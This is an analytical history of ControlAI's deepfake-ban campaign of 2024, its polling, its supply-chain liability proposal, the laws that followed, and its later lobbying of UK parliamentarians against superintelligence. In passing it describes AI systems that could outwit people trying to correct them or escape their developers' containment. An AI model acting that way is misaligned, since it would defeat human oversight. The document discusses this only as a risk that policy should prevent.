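# ControlAI's 2024 campaign to ban deepfakes and its later turn to superintelligence

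## ControlAI's origins, first campaigns and polls in 2023

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation, active in the United Kingdom and the United States, that campaigns to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Andrea Miotti founded it in 2023 and runs it. It now mainly calls on lawmakers to stop the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In the first half of 2024, however, its main campaign was for a ban on deepfakes, which few people consider an extinction risk. Before that campaign began in December 2023, ControlAI had run two shorter campaigns, published proposals for a worldwide cap on AI development, and commissioned opinion polls on both deepfakes and superhuman AI.

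### Founding, people and money

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's formation to October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a London AI company led by Connor Leahy. Miotti worked at both for a time. He listed both as affiliations on one paper from that autumn and only Conjecture on another.

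ControlAI's *About Us* describes the organisation as a private company limited by guarantee in the UK (a company without shareholders) and a 501(c)(4) in the US, a tax category for non-profits that leaves them fairly free to lobby. It lists a team of nine, led by Miotti as founder and chief executive. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture who later explained why ControlAI had chosen its early campaigns, is not listed, so his formal position is unclear. ControlAI has said that it commissioned the 2023 polls, but *About Us* names no funders and does not show whose money paid for them.

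### Two kinds of danger

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or voice recording generated by AI software. The software learns a person's face or voice from existing material, then shows them doing or saying something they never did. In ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, the word covers only fakes of people who did not consent, and only those that a reasonable person would mistake for real. Researchers often use it more broadly. *Behind the Deepfake*, a 2024 survey by Sippy, Enock and colleagues for the Alan Turing Institute in London, also counts clips made for teaching or entertainment. The harmful uses it describes include voice-cloning fraud, political forgeries such as a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, and above all pornography. It cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography.

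The fear of extinction concerns AI systems more capable than people at most things. Developers train such systems on data instead of writing their goals by hand, and nobody has a dependable way to make sure the resulting goals are compatible with human survival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, says in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the field does not know how to do this. If a system had harmful goals and could outwit the people trying to correct it, they might be unable to stop it, and everyone could die. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that opinions on the probability vary widely, but they argue that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

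### What ControlAI wanted before deepfakes

ControlAI's original programme was entirely about extinction risk. Miotti and Wasil (2023) presented it in *Taking control* as advice to the governments about to meet at Bletchley; Akash Wasil was then Miotti's colleague at ControlAI. They mainly criticised the "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary commitment under which an AI company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and promises to add safeguards or hold back if it finds any. Miotti and Wasil objected that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the company may keep scaling until somebody demonstrates a danger. They wanted AI companies to show in advance that the risk is acceptably low, as regulators require of nuclear reactor operators.

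*Taking control* makes three proposals. First, governments would set up a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only body allowed to work on the most powerful systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Second, governments would cap the computing power that anyone else may use to train a model. Third, developers of risky systems below the cap would need positive evidence of safety before going ahead. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence, so the third proposal would in effect have halted work on those systems for an unknown length of time.

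Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, turned the cap into a draft treaty. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a chip; the total number of steps in a training run serves as a rough proxy for how capable the finished model will be. The draft has two thresholds:

- Below 10^21 FLOP, the treaty would leave developers alone.
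- Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to follow national safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit development, civilian or military.

A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computing power. Miotti did not rely on the computing thresholds alone because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing, so states would have to lower the thresholds over time. Signatories would also report where their large stocks of advanced chips are, negotiate access for independent inspectors, and pass credible suspicions to the United Nations Security Council. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

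The two papers are unusually specific for campaign literature. Miotti and Wasil suggested that governments rehearse an emergency shutdown by arranging with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes, and they hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit. Deepfakes do not appear in the three proposals or the treaty's articles. The later campaign did keep the papers' insistence on reaching the developers of AI models as well as the people who use them, which became the core of the supply-chain proposal.

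### The Bletchley Park campaign

ControlAI's first campaign aimed to keep governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies at the summit. ControlAI claims four results for the campaign: it made AI a front-page subject in Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak refused to use the term "responsible scaling" even when asked to, the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies, and Sunak gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk.

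Outside sources confirm that the campaign took place and that the summit produced an agreement. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a separate group with a few billboards of its own in London, told its supporters that ControlAI was campaigning there on a larger scale. Dazed (2023) reported that 28 countries had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges the urgency of understanding AI. ControlAI offers no evidence that it influenced the text beyond the order of events, and other groups were pressing the same governments in the same weeks. One of them, PauseAI, held protests on 21 October and planned another at Bletchley Park.

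In its campaign summary, ControlAI describes the major labs as "admitting that AGI has a 10-25% chance of wiping out humanity". But in his own draft treaty, Miotti attributes that range to one person, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and gives it as the chance of a "civilizational catastrophe", which need not mean human extinction.

### The campaign over the EU AI Act

The second campaign followed within weeks and concerned the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, and by the autumn of 2023 it was negotiating the final text with the European Parliament and the member states. The talks stalled on 10 November. Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt into products (Bareis, 2023). Parliament and Spain, which held the rotating presidency, had proposed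 stricter duties for the most powerful of these models.

ControlAI opposed the exemption for two reasons, set out in its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. It argued that an exemption would leave the most dangerous systems unregulated and would put liability on small firms that build products on somebody else's model and have little say over how that model behaves. The second argument doesn't depend on any view about extinction, so it could appeal to people who had never thought about the subject.

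ControlAI says it "defeated" the exemption. The final Act put special requirements on foundation models trained with computing power above a certain threshold, which was the outcome ControlAI wanted, but how much ControlAI contributed to it is much harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* made a similar case against the three governments, and Don't Spy EU's *‘Self-regulation’ of AI foundation models by their providers* reported that dozens of European non-profits had unresolved objections to the Act, including corporate interference over foundation models. Parliament also defended its own position. Independent coverage supports ControlAI's more modest claim that it drew media attention to the dispute. On 29 November, Davies (2023) reported its polling in the Euronews article *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, alongside an open letter from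 the science and democracy organisation Atomium.

Davies's coverage of the poll left out a qualification. Davies wrote that over 80% of 1,000 respondents in four countries wanted the companies creating AI models to be legally liable for damages. ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023) gives that figure for people who would hold model creators "either wholly or partially responsible", and its samples add up to 4,393, with more than 1,000 in each country.

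### The YouGov polls on a deepfake ban

That survey was one of two that ControlAI commissioned from the polling company YouGov in 2023, and between them they supplied the figures with which it opened the deepfake campaign. YouGov ran both online and weighted each sample to represent the country's adults. ControlAI's *Poll Results* gives these answers on a ban on non-consensual deepfakes:

| Country | Fieldwork in 2023 | Sample | Support a ban | Oppose a ban |
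|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18–19 October | 2,086 | 86% | 5% |
| Spain | 21–28 November | 1,110 | 82% | 11% |
| France | 21–28 November | 1,095 | 77% | 10% |
| Italy | 21–28 November | 1,052 | 74% | 12% |
| Germany | 21–28 November | 1,136 | none given | none given |

ControlAI lists the German sample but gives no German result on the ban, and does not explain why. YouGov did ask Germans other questions, since ControlAI reports that 68% of German respondents supported government oversight of large training runs.

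Sampling error does not threaten the main finding, because it would be between about 1.5 and 3 percentage points for random samples of these sizes, and the smallest lead in the table is 62 points. The wording is a bigger concern because ControlAI does not print the question, and its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) describes the same 86% once as support for a ban on "deep-fakes" and once as support for a ban on "non-consensual deepfakes". Only the first ban would apply to a film studio that makes a consenting actor look younger.

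According to ControlAI, 74% of British voters agreed that policy should aim to prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% wanted to prevent it outright. Miotti and Wasil leave out "rapidly" and cite the 74% as the share of people who want government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". At least one of the two versions is imprecise, and the difference seems to matter to respondents, since support for outright prevention was 14 points lower.

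The ban question can show that few people objected to outlawing deepfakes when an interviewer raised the idea, but not that they would have raised it themselves or that it would change their vote. In the British poll, 66% agreed that AI is an important issue for public policy, but that is easy to agree with, and YouGov would have had to compare AI with housing or the health service to learn more. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about regulation and worry separately in April 2023, it found support for regulating AI but little day-to-day concern. People can also want a rule without trusting those who would enforce it. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 17% of Conservative and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could handle AI.

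Support for a ban also does not show whom people want the law to punish, which was the most contentious part of ControlAI's proposal. In Britain, 79% said technology companies should be liable for harms their technology causes, and no more than 6% in any of the four continental countries wanted to hold only the distributors of AI models responsible. Those answers favour ControlAI's general approach, but they concern AI harms in general. Someone who gave them might still object to suing the developer of an image model because a stranger used it to fake a nude photograph.

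In an independent Turing Institute survey, Sippy and colleagues questioned 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024 and found that 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Asked to pick remedies from a list, 72.1% chose strict legislation against making and distributing harmful deepfakes, 71.8% chose bans on platforms that host them, and 60.8% chose bans on the applications that create them. Only 0.3% thought that nothing should be done. The 72.1% is lower than ControlAI's 86%, but choosing from a long list is different from answering a single question for or against, so the gap is not evidence that support had fallen. The lower figure for applications suggests that support is somewhat weaker for restricting the tools than for restricting the people who use them to make deepfakes. The list had no option for the developers of the underlying models.

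In a police survey, the consultancy Crest Advisory interviewed 1,700 people in England and Wales about sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. About a quarter thought it was acceptable to view, share, create or sell them, or felt neutral about it, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*. That group includes neutral people who did not approve, but it is much larger than the 5% who opposed a ban in ControlAI's poll, and some of the 86% who supported one may not hold that view strongly.

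ControlAI was already linking deepfakes to wider risks from AI when it presented these figures. Halfway through, *Poll Results* turns from the ban to the public's distrust of AI companies, then to something "much worse" than deepfakes: executives who admit that AI could "kill us all" and go on building more powerful models in "a race towards godlike AI". It then cites the 69% of Britons who want government to regulate state-of-the-art AI, and argues that such regulation would greatly reduce existential risk and also make deepfakes much harder to produce. The 69% is a poll finding, but both consequences are ControlAI's own inference. The claim about deepfakes looks weak, because the tools were already cheap and widespread. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report according to which a minute of deepfake pornography could be made free, in less than 25 minutes, from one clear photograph.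 Rules for the largest new models would do little about such software. *Poll Results* still ends by inviting readers to sign up and help ban deepfakes.

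## The proposed ban and its supporters, December 2023 to June 2024

ControlAI wanted governments to outlaw deepfakes and make the companies behind the technology legally responsible for them. It outlined the plan in a post of 31 January 2024, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). Miotti and Wasil (2024) set out the full version in February, in *Combatting deepfakes*. They cite steep increases, such as a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023, and the campaign was later accused of cherry-picking its statistics. The policy depends less on those numbers than on an argument about who can stop a deepfake.

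### The supply chain and its duties

Miotti and Wasil divide the making of a deepfake among four parties, which they call the deepfake supply chain:

| Party | Their examples | What the law would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers, who train the AI | OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, Midjourney | Safeguards against sexual and fraudulent deepfakes that users cannot easily get round; training data free of illegal material |
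| Model providers, who give users access to it | OpenAI, DeepFaceLab, the MrDeepFakes forum | Monitoring of users, detection of attempts to make deepfakes, withdrawal of access |
| Compute providers, who rent out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM | The same as for model providers |
| Creators | Potentially billions of people | No making or spreading of deepfakes, on pain of prosecution and lawsuits from victims |

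Creating or spreading a deepfake would be a crime, while the companies would be liable for negligence. Ordinarily a victim has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care, but Miotti and Wasil want to put the burden of proof on the company, as they did in *Taking control*.

They are less consistent about training data. At one point they want developers to guarantee that their datasets contain nothing illegal, and at another to use reasonable techniques to keep illegal material out. The difference matters for datasets like LAION-5B, a vast set of images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and many other models. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in 2023, and the organisation behind it voluntarily withdrew it. A developer who had filtered such a dataset carefully but missed one picture would have broken the guarantee, but might still have used reasonable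 techniques.

The precedent for the duty to monitor users is banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities and report suspicious transactions. The precedent for the developers' safeguards is the GPS chip, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use it in a weapon. The second comparison is weaker because a chip can measure its own speed, whereas an image model cannot determine from a photograph whether the woman in it has consented.

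### Why punish more than the users

A few companies supply the technology and billions of people can use it, so Miotti and Wasil expected deepfakes to keep spreading under any law that targeted only users. Victims often cannot find out who made a deepfake. In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. Reports suggested that the girls did not know which boys were responsible or whether the images still existed.

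Removing the images afterwards is usually too late. Toura (2024), a policy analyst at ControlAI, compared the existing approach to whack-a-mole in *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy*, an article ControlAI paid to place in the Scottish politics magazine *Holyrood*. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift had drawn more than 47 million views that January before they came down. Toura thought it more practical to regulate a small number of well-funded AI and cloud companies than to chase millions of often anonymous people.

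Miotti and Wasil also discuss a political case. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November instead of voting in that Tuesday's primary. Miotti and Wasil write that under existing law, prosecutors might have pursued the call's creator for election fraud if they could identify that person, but the companies that supplied the tools would have faced no consequences. The next person to try it could have downloaded the software and worked unobserved.

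Under the proposal, the creator would be clearly liable under criminal and civil law. If investigators traced the voice to a company that had failed to monitor or verify its users, it could also face a lawsuit and penalties. Miotti and Wasil expected this threat to make companies look for malicious requests in advance and search their records afterwards.

The incentive is plausible, but it would protect Biden better than most victims. A company can block imitations of a president's voice, but it has no comparable way to recognise the voice of somebody's daughter in a fake plea for money. The words of the New Hampshire message might not have looked suspicious on their own. The four parties also do not include the telephone companies that carried the calls.

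### Models that anyone can download

Miotti and Wasil also write that malicious users "would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs". An API (application programming interface) lets people send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E this way, so it could log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. DeepFaceLab users download the software and run it on their own computers, so its developers can't monitor them or take the software back.

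The paper presents API access only as one measure that providers could adopt. In practice, the duties would come close to requiring it, since developers cannot monitor what people do with downloaded copies of a model. Publishing a model like Stable Diffusion for download would then probably count as negligence. A developer might avoid this by making the model incapable of producing deepfakes, but the safeguard would have to keep working even when users modified their copies. Miotti and Wasil themselves mention providers who offer "tweaked" models that are better at making deepfakes.

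People who think open release is the main source of the problem would count this in the proposal's favour. The drawback is that artists, researchers and small firms use downloadable models for harmless work, and image generation would pass to companies able to run a monitored service. Miotti and Wasil answer three objections to their proposal, none of which concerns the loss of open models.

The law could also do little about copies already in circulation. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, and that some people run it on their own hardware, where cloud companies cannot monitor its use. New rules would therefore have worked slowly, as older tools became outdated.

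### Free speech, watermarks and existing law

The first objection Miotti and Wasil answer is that a ban would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They reply that the law already limits defamation and copyright infringement, and that courts have worked out exceptions that a deepfake law could copy. This shows that some ban could be constitutional, but it supports a broad ban less strongly, because the Supreme Court sided with the publisher in both cases they cite, *New York Times v. Sullivan* and *Hustler v. Falwell*.

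ControlAI says on its policy page that satire and memes would stay legal because they fall outside its definition of a deepfake. Many would fall outside it, but a satirical video of a politician meets every part of the definition in the February paper if it is made without consent and is realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. The legislation would need an express exception to keep such videos legal.

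Some people would prefer to require watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise AI-generated material. Miotti and Wasil reply that a woman in a fake pornographic video may be just as distressed if it is labelled, and that a Harvard team had shown that a determined attacker can remove watermarks. The first reply is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with their own definition, since a reasonable person would not mistake a clearly labelled fake for a real video. Read literally, the ban would miss some of the pornography they use to argue for it. The second reply also applies to their own plan, because determined attackers can remove safeguards from a downloaded model. Yet Miotti and Wasil ask only that developers' safeguards be hard to circumvent, a lower standard than they set for watermarks.

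They were largely right about existing law. The United States had no federal statute specifically on deepfakes. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 had made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent and had put duties on social media companies, but it did not apply to creators or AI developers. Miotti and Wasil thought that the Criminal Justice Bill, then before Parliament, might reach toolmakers through an offence concerning equipment for intimate images. They may have read too much into the bill, since the government described the offence as installing equipment to take or record images, which sounds more like hidden cameras. They also worried, rightly as it turned out, that prosecutors would have to prove intent, so that the maker of a "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, could claim to serve only consenting customers.

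### The coalition and a letter with the same title

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, also campaigned for a ban. It says in *Combatting Deepfakes* that it launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024, and it lists ControlAI among the supporters. ControlAI says that it "spearheaded" the coalition. Both may be fair descriptions of a joint effort, and the two organisations' websites share some sentences about the ban. The institute was still announcing new members in August, whereas ControlAI dates the end of its own campaign to June.

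Most of the members had no history of worrying about extinction. They included the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, the children's charity Plan International and the student group Encode Justice. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, was an exception. The singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance joined on 2 August 2024 (Cumming, 2024, *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*). Lennox supported the core of ControlAI's proposal, which was to hold technology companies accountable alongside the creators and distributors of fake sexual content. Actors and musicians wanted this to protect their livelihoods, and the women's groups wanted it to fight sexual abuse.

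The open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) is easy to confuse with the campaign. It appeared on 21 February, three weeks after ControlAI's post of the same title, and its definition of a deepfake is very close to ControlAI's. The lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In the press release, PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), the organisers credit ControlAI only with helping to promote the letter by email, so it is unclear who borrowed from whom.

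The signatories asked for somewhat less than ControlAI did. They wanted criminal penalties for people who knowingly create or spread *harmful* deepfakes, and liability for software developers and distributors whose safeguards are too easy to circumvent. The letter's main recommendations do not mention compute providers. The signatories also wanted a complete ban on deepfake child pornography, even of fictional children, and encouraged tamper-proof seals on authentic recordings. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) put the number of signatures above 850 two days after publication, and the total later passed 1,600.

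### Support from British politicians

ControlAI says that 64 UK legislators publicly endorsed its policy, but the list under its *Campaign Statement* has 63 names. They come from the Commons, the Lords and all three devolved legislatures, and range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the Conservative Miriam Cates. "Endorsed its policy" slightly overstates their support. The statement is a few sentences long and commits supporters to holding to account those who produce deepfake technology, create or enable deepfakes, or help them spread. It does not mention negligence, monitoring users or restricting downloads.

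One supporter, the Labour peer Lord Browne, did argue for the substance of the ban in the House of Lords on 13 February 2024. In the exchange, which Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces, he cited a YouGov poll on banning deepfakes and pointed out that all the major cloud companies had a presence in Britain. He asked the government to make developers show how they were preventing deepfakes. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that an outright ban on creating deepfakes "presents a number of challenges". He defended the existing law, which punished sharing, on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales.

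Kevin Stewart of the Scottish National Party, who was also on ControlAI's list, lodged a motion in the Scottish Parliament on 29 February. *ControlAI Campaign* (Stewart, 2024) asked the Parliament to support the campaign's goals and called on the UK government to consider making developers and service providers liable for negligence. Eighteen other members signed it. The motion endorsed ControlAI by name and was much closer to its policy than the *Campaign Statement* was, but it was a statement by 19 members, not a decision of the Parliament.

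ControlAI also drafted legislation for Britain and the United States, and offered MPs a complete bill and a shorter amendment that could be attached to another bill. There is no sign that anyone introduced either. Lord Clement-Jones, who was on ControlAI's list, tabled an amendment against sexual deepfakes, but nothing connects its wording to ControlAI's draft.

### What became law

The British government changed its mind about the creation of deepfakes two months after Camrose's answer. In *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation*, published on 16 April 2024, ministers announced an offence of making a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, punishable by an unlimited fine. The offence covered people who acted maliciously, for instance to cause alarm or humiliation, and put no duty on any company.

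ControlAI lists the announcement among the media items on its website. The government did not mention ControlAI in the announcement, but quoted a former *Love Island* contestant who had campaigned on the issue and an editor at *Glamour* magazine. Norris (2024), a Labour MP, also claimed credit for it in *Win in campaign against deepfake pornography*, pointing out that the government had earlier rejected his own amendment to the same effect. The timing is equally consistent with some influence from ControlAI or from any of these others. The announced law would punish only creators, an approach ControlAI had said would fail.

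The Commons added the offence of making a sexual deepfake to the Criminal Justice Bill on 15 May, but the bill lapsed when Rishi Sunak called a general election a week later, so the offence never took effect. In January 2025 a minister in the new Labour government told Parliament, according to Hansard, that making a sexual deepfake was still legal.

Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, did more than anyone else on record to change that. She introduced her own bill, which based the offence on the victim's consent instead of the creator's motive. The law professor Clare McGlynn helped to develop it, according to her *Parliament Debates Proposed Deepfake Law* (2025). Owen's talks with the founder of a survivors' campaign inspired the part that made it a crime to ask someone else for a deepfake, according to UKTN's *Traumatising deepfake AI porn must be banned, says Baroness Owen* (2024). The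 government put both elements into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. After a public outcry over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, Davies-Jones (2026) announced in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* that the offences would apply from 6 February 2026.

ControlAI lists Owen as a supporter, so it may have had some part in this. But Owen and McGlynn credit McGlynn and the survivor.

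British law began to apply to the companies four months later. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, with up to three years in prison. Two features of the offence resemble what Miotti and Wasil had wanted. Prosecutors need not prove what the maker intended, because the test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for that use. Defendants can also avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images, so the burden of proof on this point falls on them, as it did in ControlAI's proposal.

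The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Hern (2024) reported in *Labour considers banning AI tools that fake nude images* that the think tank Labour Together had proposed a ban on nudification tools as early as March 2024, along with a duty on general-purpose AI developers and web hosts to take reasonable steps. Jess Phillips, the minister who announced the ban in December 2025, had supported ControlAI's statement. But Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, attributed the government's clause to its strategy on violence against women and to an amendment from another peer, Baroness Bertin.

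The ban is also much narrower than ControlAI's proposal. It applies to developers and providers of AI models, but mainly where the tool is plainly for fake nudes. Its application to general-purpose systems that can also produce them is less clear. Hosting companies are exempt if they did not know what a customer had stored and remove it promptly once they do, so compute providers have no general duty to monitor customers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains an offence covering generators of child sexual abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison but still had no start date in August 2026. None of these British offences would apply to a fake call from a politician.

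Not all of them extend to Scotland either. Wilson (2026) reports in *Scottish Government proposes criminalising intimate deepfake creation* that the Scottish government was still consulting on an offence of creating intimate deepfakes two years after Stewart's motion.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law in May 2025. It targets people who publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Like the Online Safety Act, it applies after someone has made the image. The NO FAKES Act would go further and give Americans a right over their own voice and likeness. Miotti and Wasil had praised an early draft for making companies liable, but in mid-2026 SAG-AFTRA was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Gadget Review's *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes* reports that the advocacy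 group Public Knowledge warned the current text could suppress satire. ControlAI's definition has the same problem.

European Union negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban nudification apps as part of a revision of the AI Act. Euronews' *Meloni's AI warning highlights Europe’s fight against ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that the ban was expected to be fully enforceable by December. Like the British ban, it targets suppliers of a particular kind of tool. In June 2025, Denmark's government had proposed something closer to ControlAI's general ban, which would give people rights over their own face and voice and prohibit deepfakes made without consent, whether sexual or not. No public record links ControlAI to the American, European or Danish measures.

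## The turn to superintelligence, June 2024 to December 2026

ControlAI's change of campaign has no clear date. ControlAI's *Superintelligence Campaign* says the new campaign began in June 2024, but in January 2025 ControlAI still listed the deepfake campaign as ongoing. It later changed the end date to June 2024. The two campaigns may have overlapped, or ControlAI may have been slow to update a page. By September 2024, its staff were asking British parliamentarians to support a statement about extinction.

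*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and several colleagues published in October 2024, replaced the deepfake proposal as ControlAI's main policy. It has three stages. Governments would first forbid superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI systems that can rapidly improve other AI systems or escape the environment their developers keep them in. International institutions would then stop rival countries from undermining the ban. Once those institutions were in place, researchers would try to build transformative AI that stays under human control. The plan was much closer to *Taking control* than to anything ControlAI had published on deepfakes.

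In March 2025, ControlAI published the Direct Institutional Plan, a programme for getting such policies adopted. ControlAI drafts measures against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then explains the danger to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. Its staff had already been working this way in Britain for about six months before the plan came out.

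### How the briefings work

ControlAI first sends a cold email to a parliamentarian. If the parliamentarian agrees to meet, usually two staff members explain the risk and ask the parliamentarian to sign the campaign statement. They then ask signatories to comment publicly in their own words, and later to act in Parliament, for instance by asking a question or sponsoring an amendment.

Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords 35% and devolved legislators 22%.

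Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of the statement told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. She says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because each was taking a risk alone. The number of supporters then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

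She found that a politician's party mattered less than their background, such as a computer science degree or earlier work on environmental problems. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they were supposed to do about it, and she now raises practical next steps earlier. She also advises campaigners to give every party the same message and to decide in advance which parts of a policy they can give up.

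These lessons are plausible, but they come from the person who gave the briefings and concern only people who agreed to one, so they can't show how often a cold email works. García Martínez also gives some of the credit to outside events. One is the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which ControlAI no longer campaigned on but which led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate.

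### What the parliamentarians signed

The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. It opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent systems that "would compromise national and global security". In the version ControlAI publishes, it asks only that Britain deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto.

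ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but a parliamentarian could sign the statement and still prefer licensing or compulsory safety tests. García Martínez says the statement was meant to build awareness first, and that ControlAI began discussing a ban with supporters as they came to understand the problem.

Some supporters did come to favour prohibiting superintelligence, while others wanted different measures. When the number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it. *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*, an article by the Christian charity CARE, also quotes the Bishop of Oxford, who wanted a watchdog for AI in the public sector and minimum testing standards for companies. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who became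 a leading voice of the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI industry.

In February 2024 Viscount Camrose, then a minister, resisted an outright ban on creating deepfakes. He is now one of the supporters ControlAI displays most prominently.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures, and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. That would account for roughly 80 signatures at most, if each meeting was with a different politician. The rest presumably came from people who signed by email or before their meeting.

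### Debates in Parliament

The House of Lords debated the danger twice in January 2026. On 8 January, one speaker said that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25% (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In 2023, ControlAI had treated the same estimate as the chance of extinction.

Lord Hunt, a Labour signatory, opened the 29 January debate. He said he was "no Luddite" and asked the government to build safeguards into the development of superintelligence and seek an international agreement (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The minister declined to support an international moratorium, replying that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

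ControlAI's allies say it "spearheaded" both debates. Given Hunt's signature, ControlAI probably had some role in the second, but other groups were also involved. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI on 10 December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

### A comparison with other campaigns

The most detailed assessment of the sign-ups appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. In it, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with eight other British campaigns, using figures on signatures, time, staff and each campaign's starting advantages. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

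They conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they found, and that funding its work with lawmakers is probably among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from superintelligence. The table gives their totals for the campaigns that are easiest to compare. The yearly rates for MPs alone are calculated from their figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
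|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | about 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

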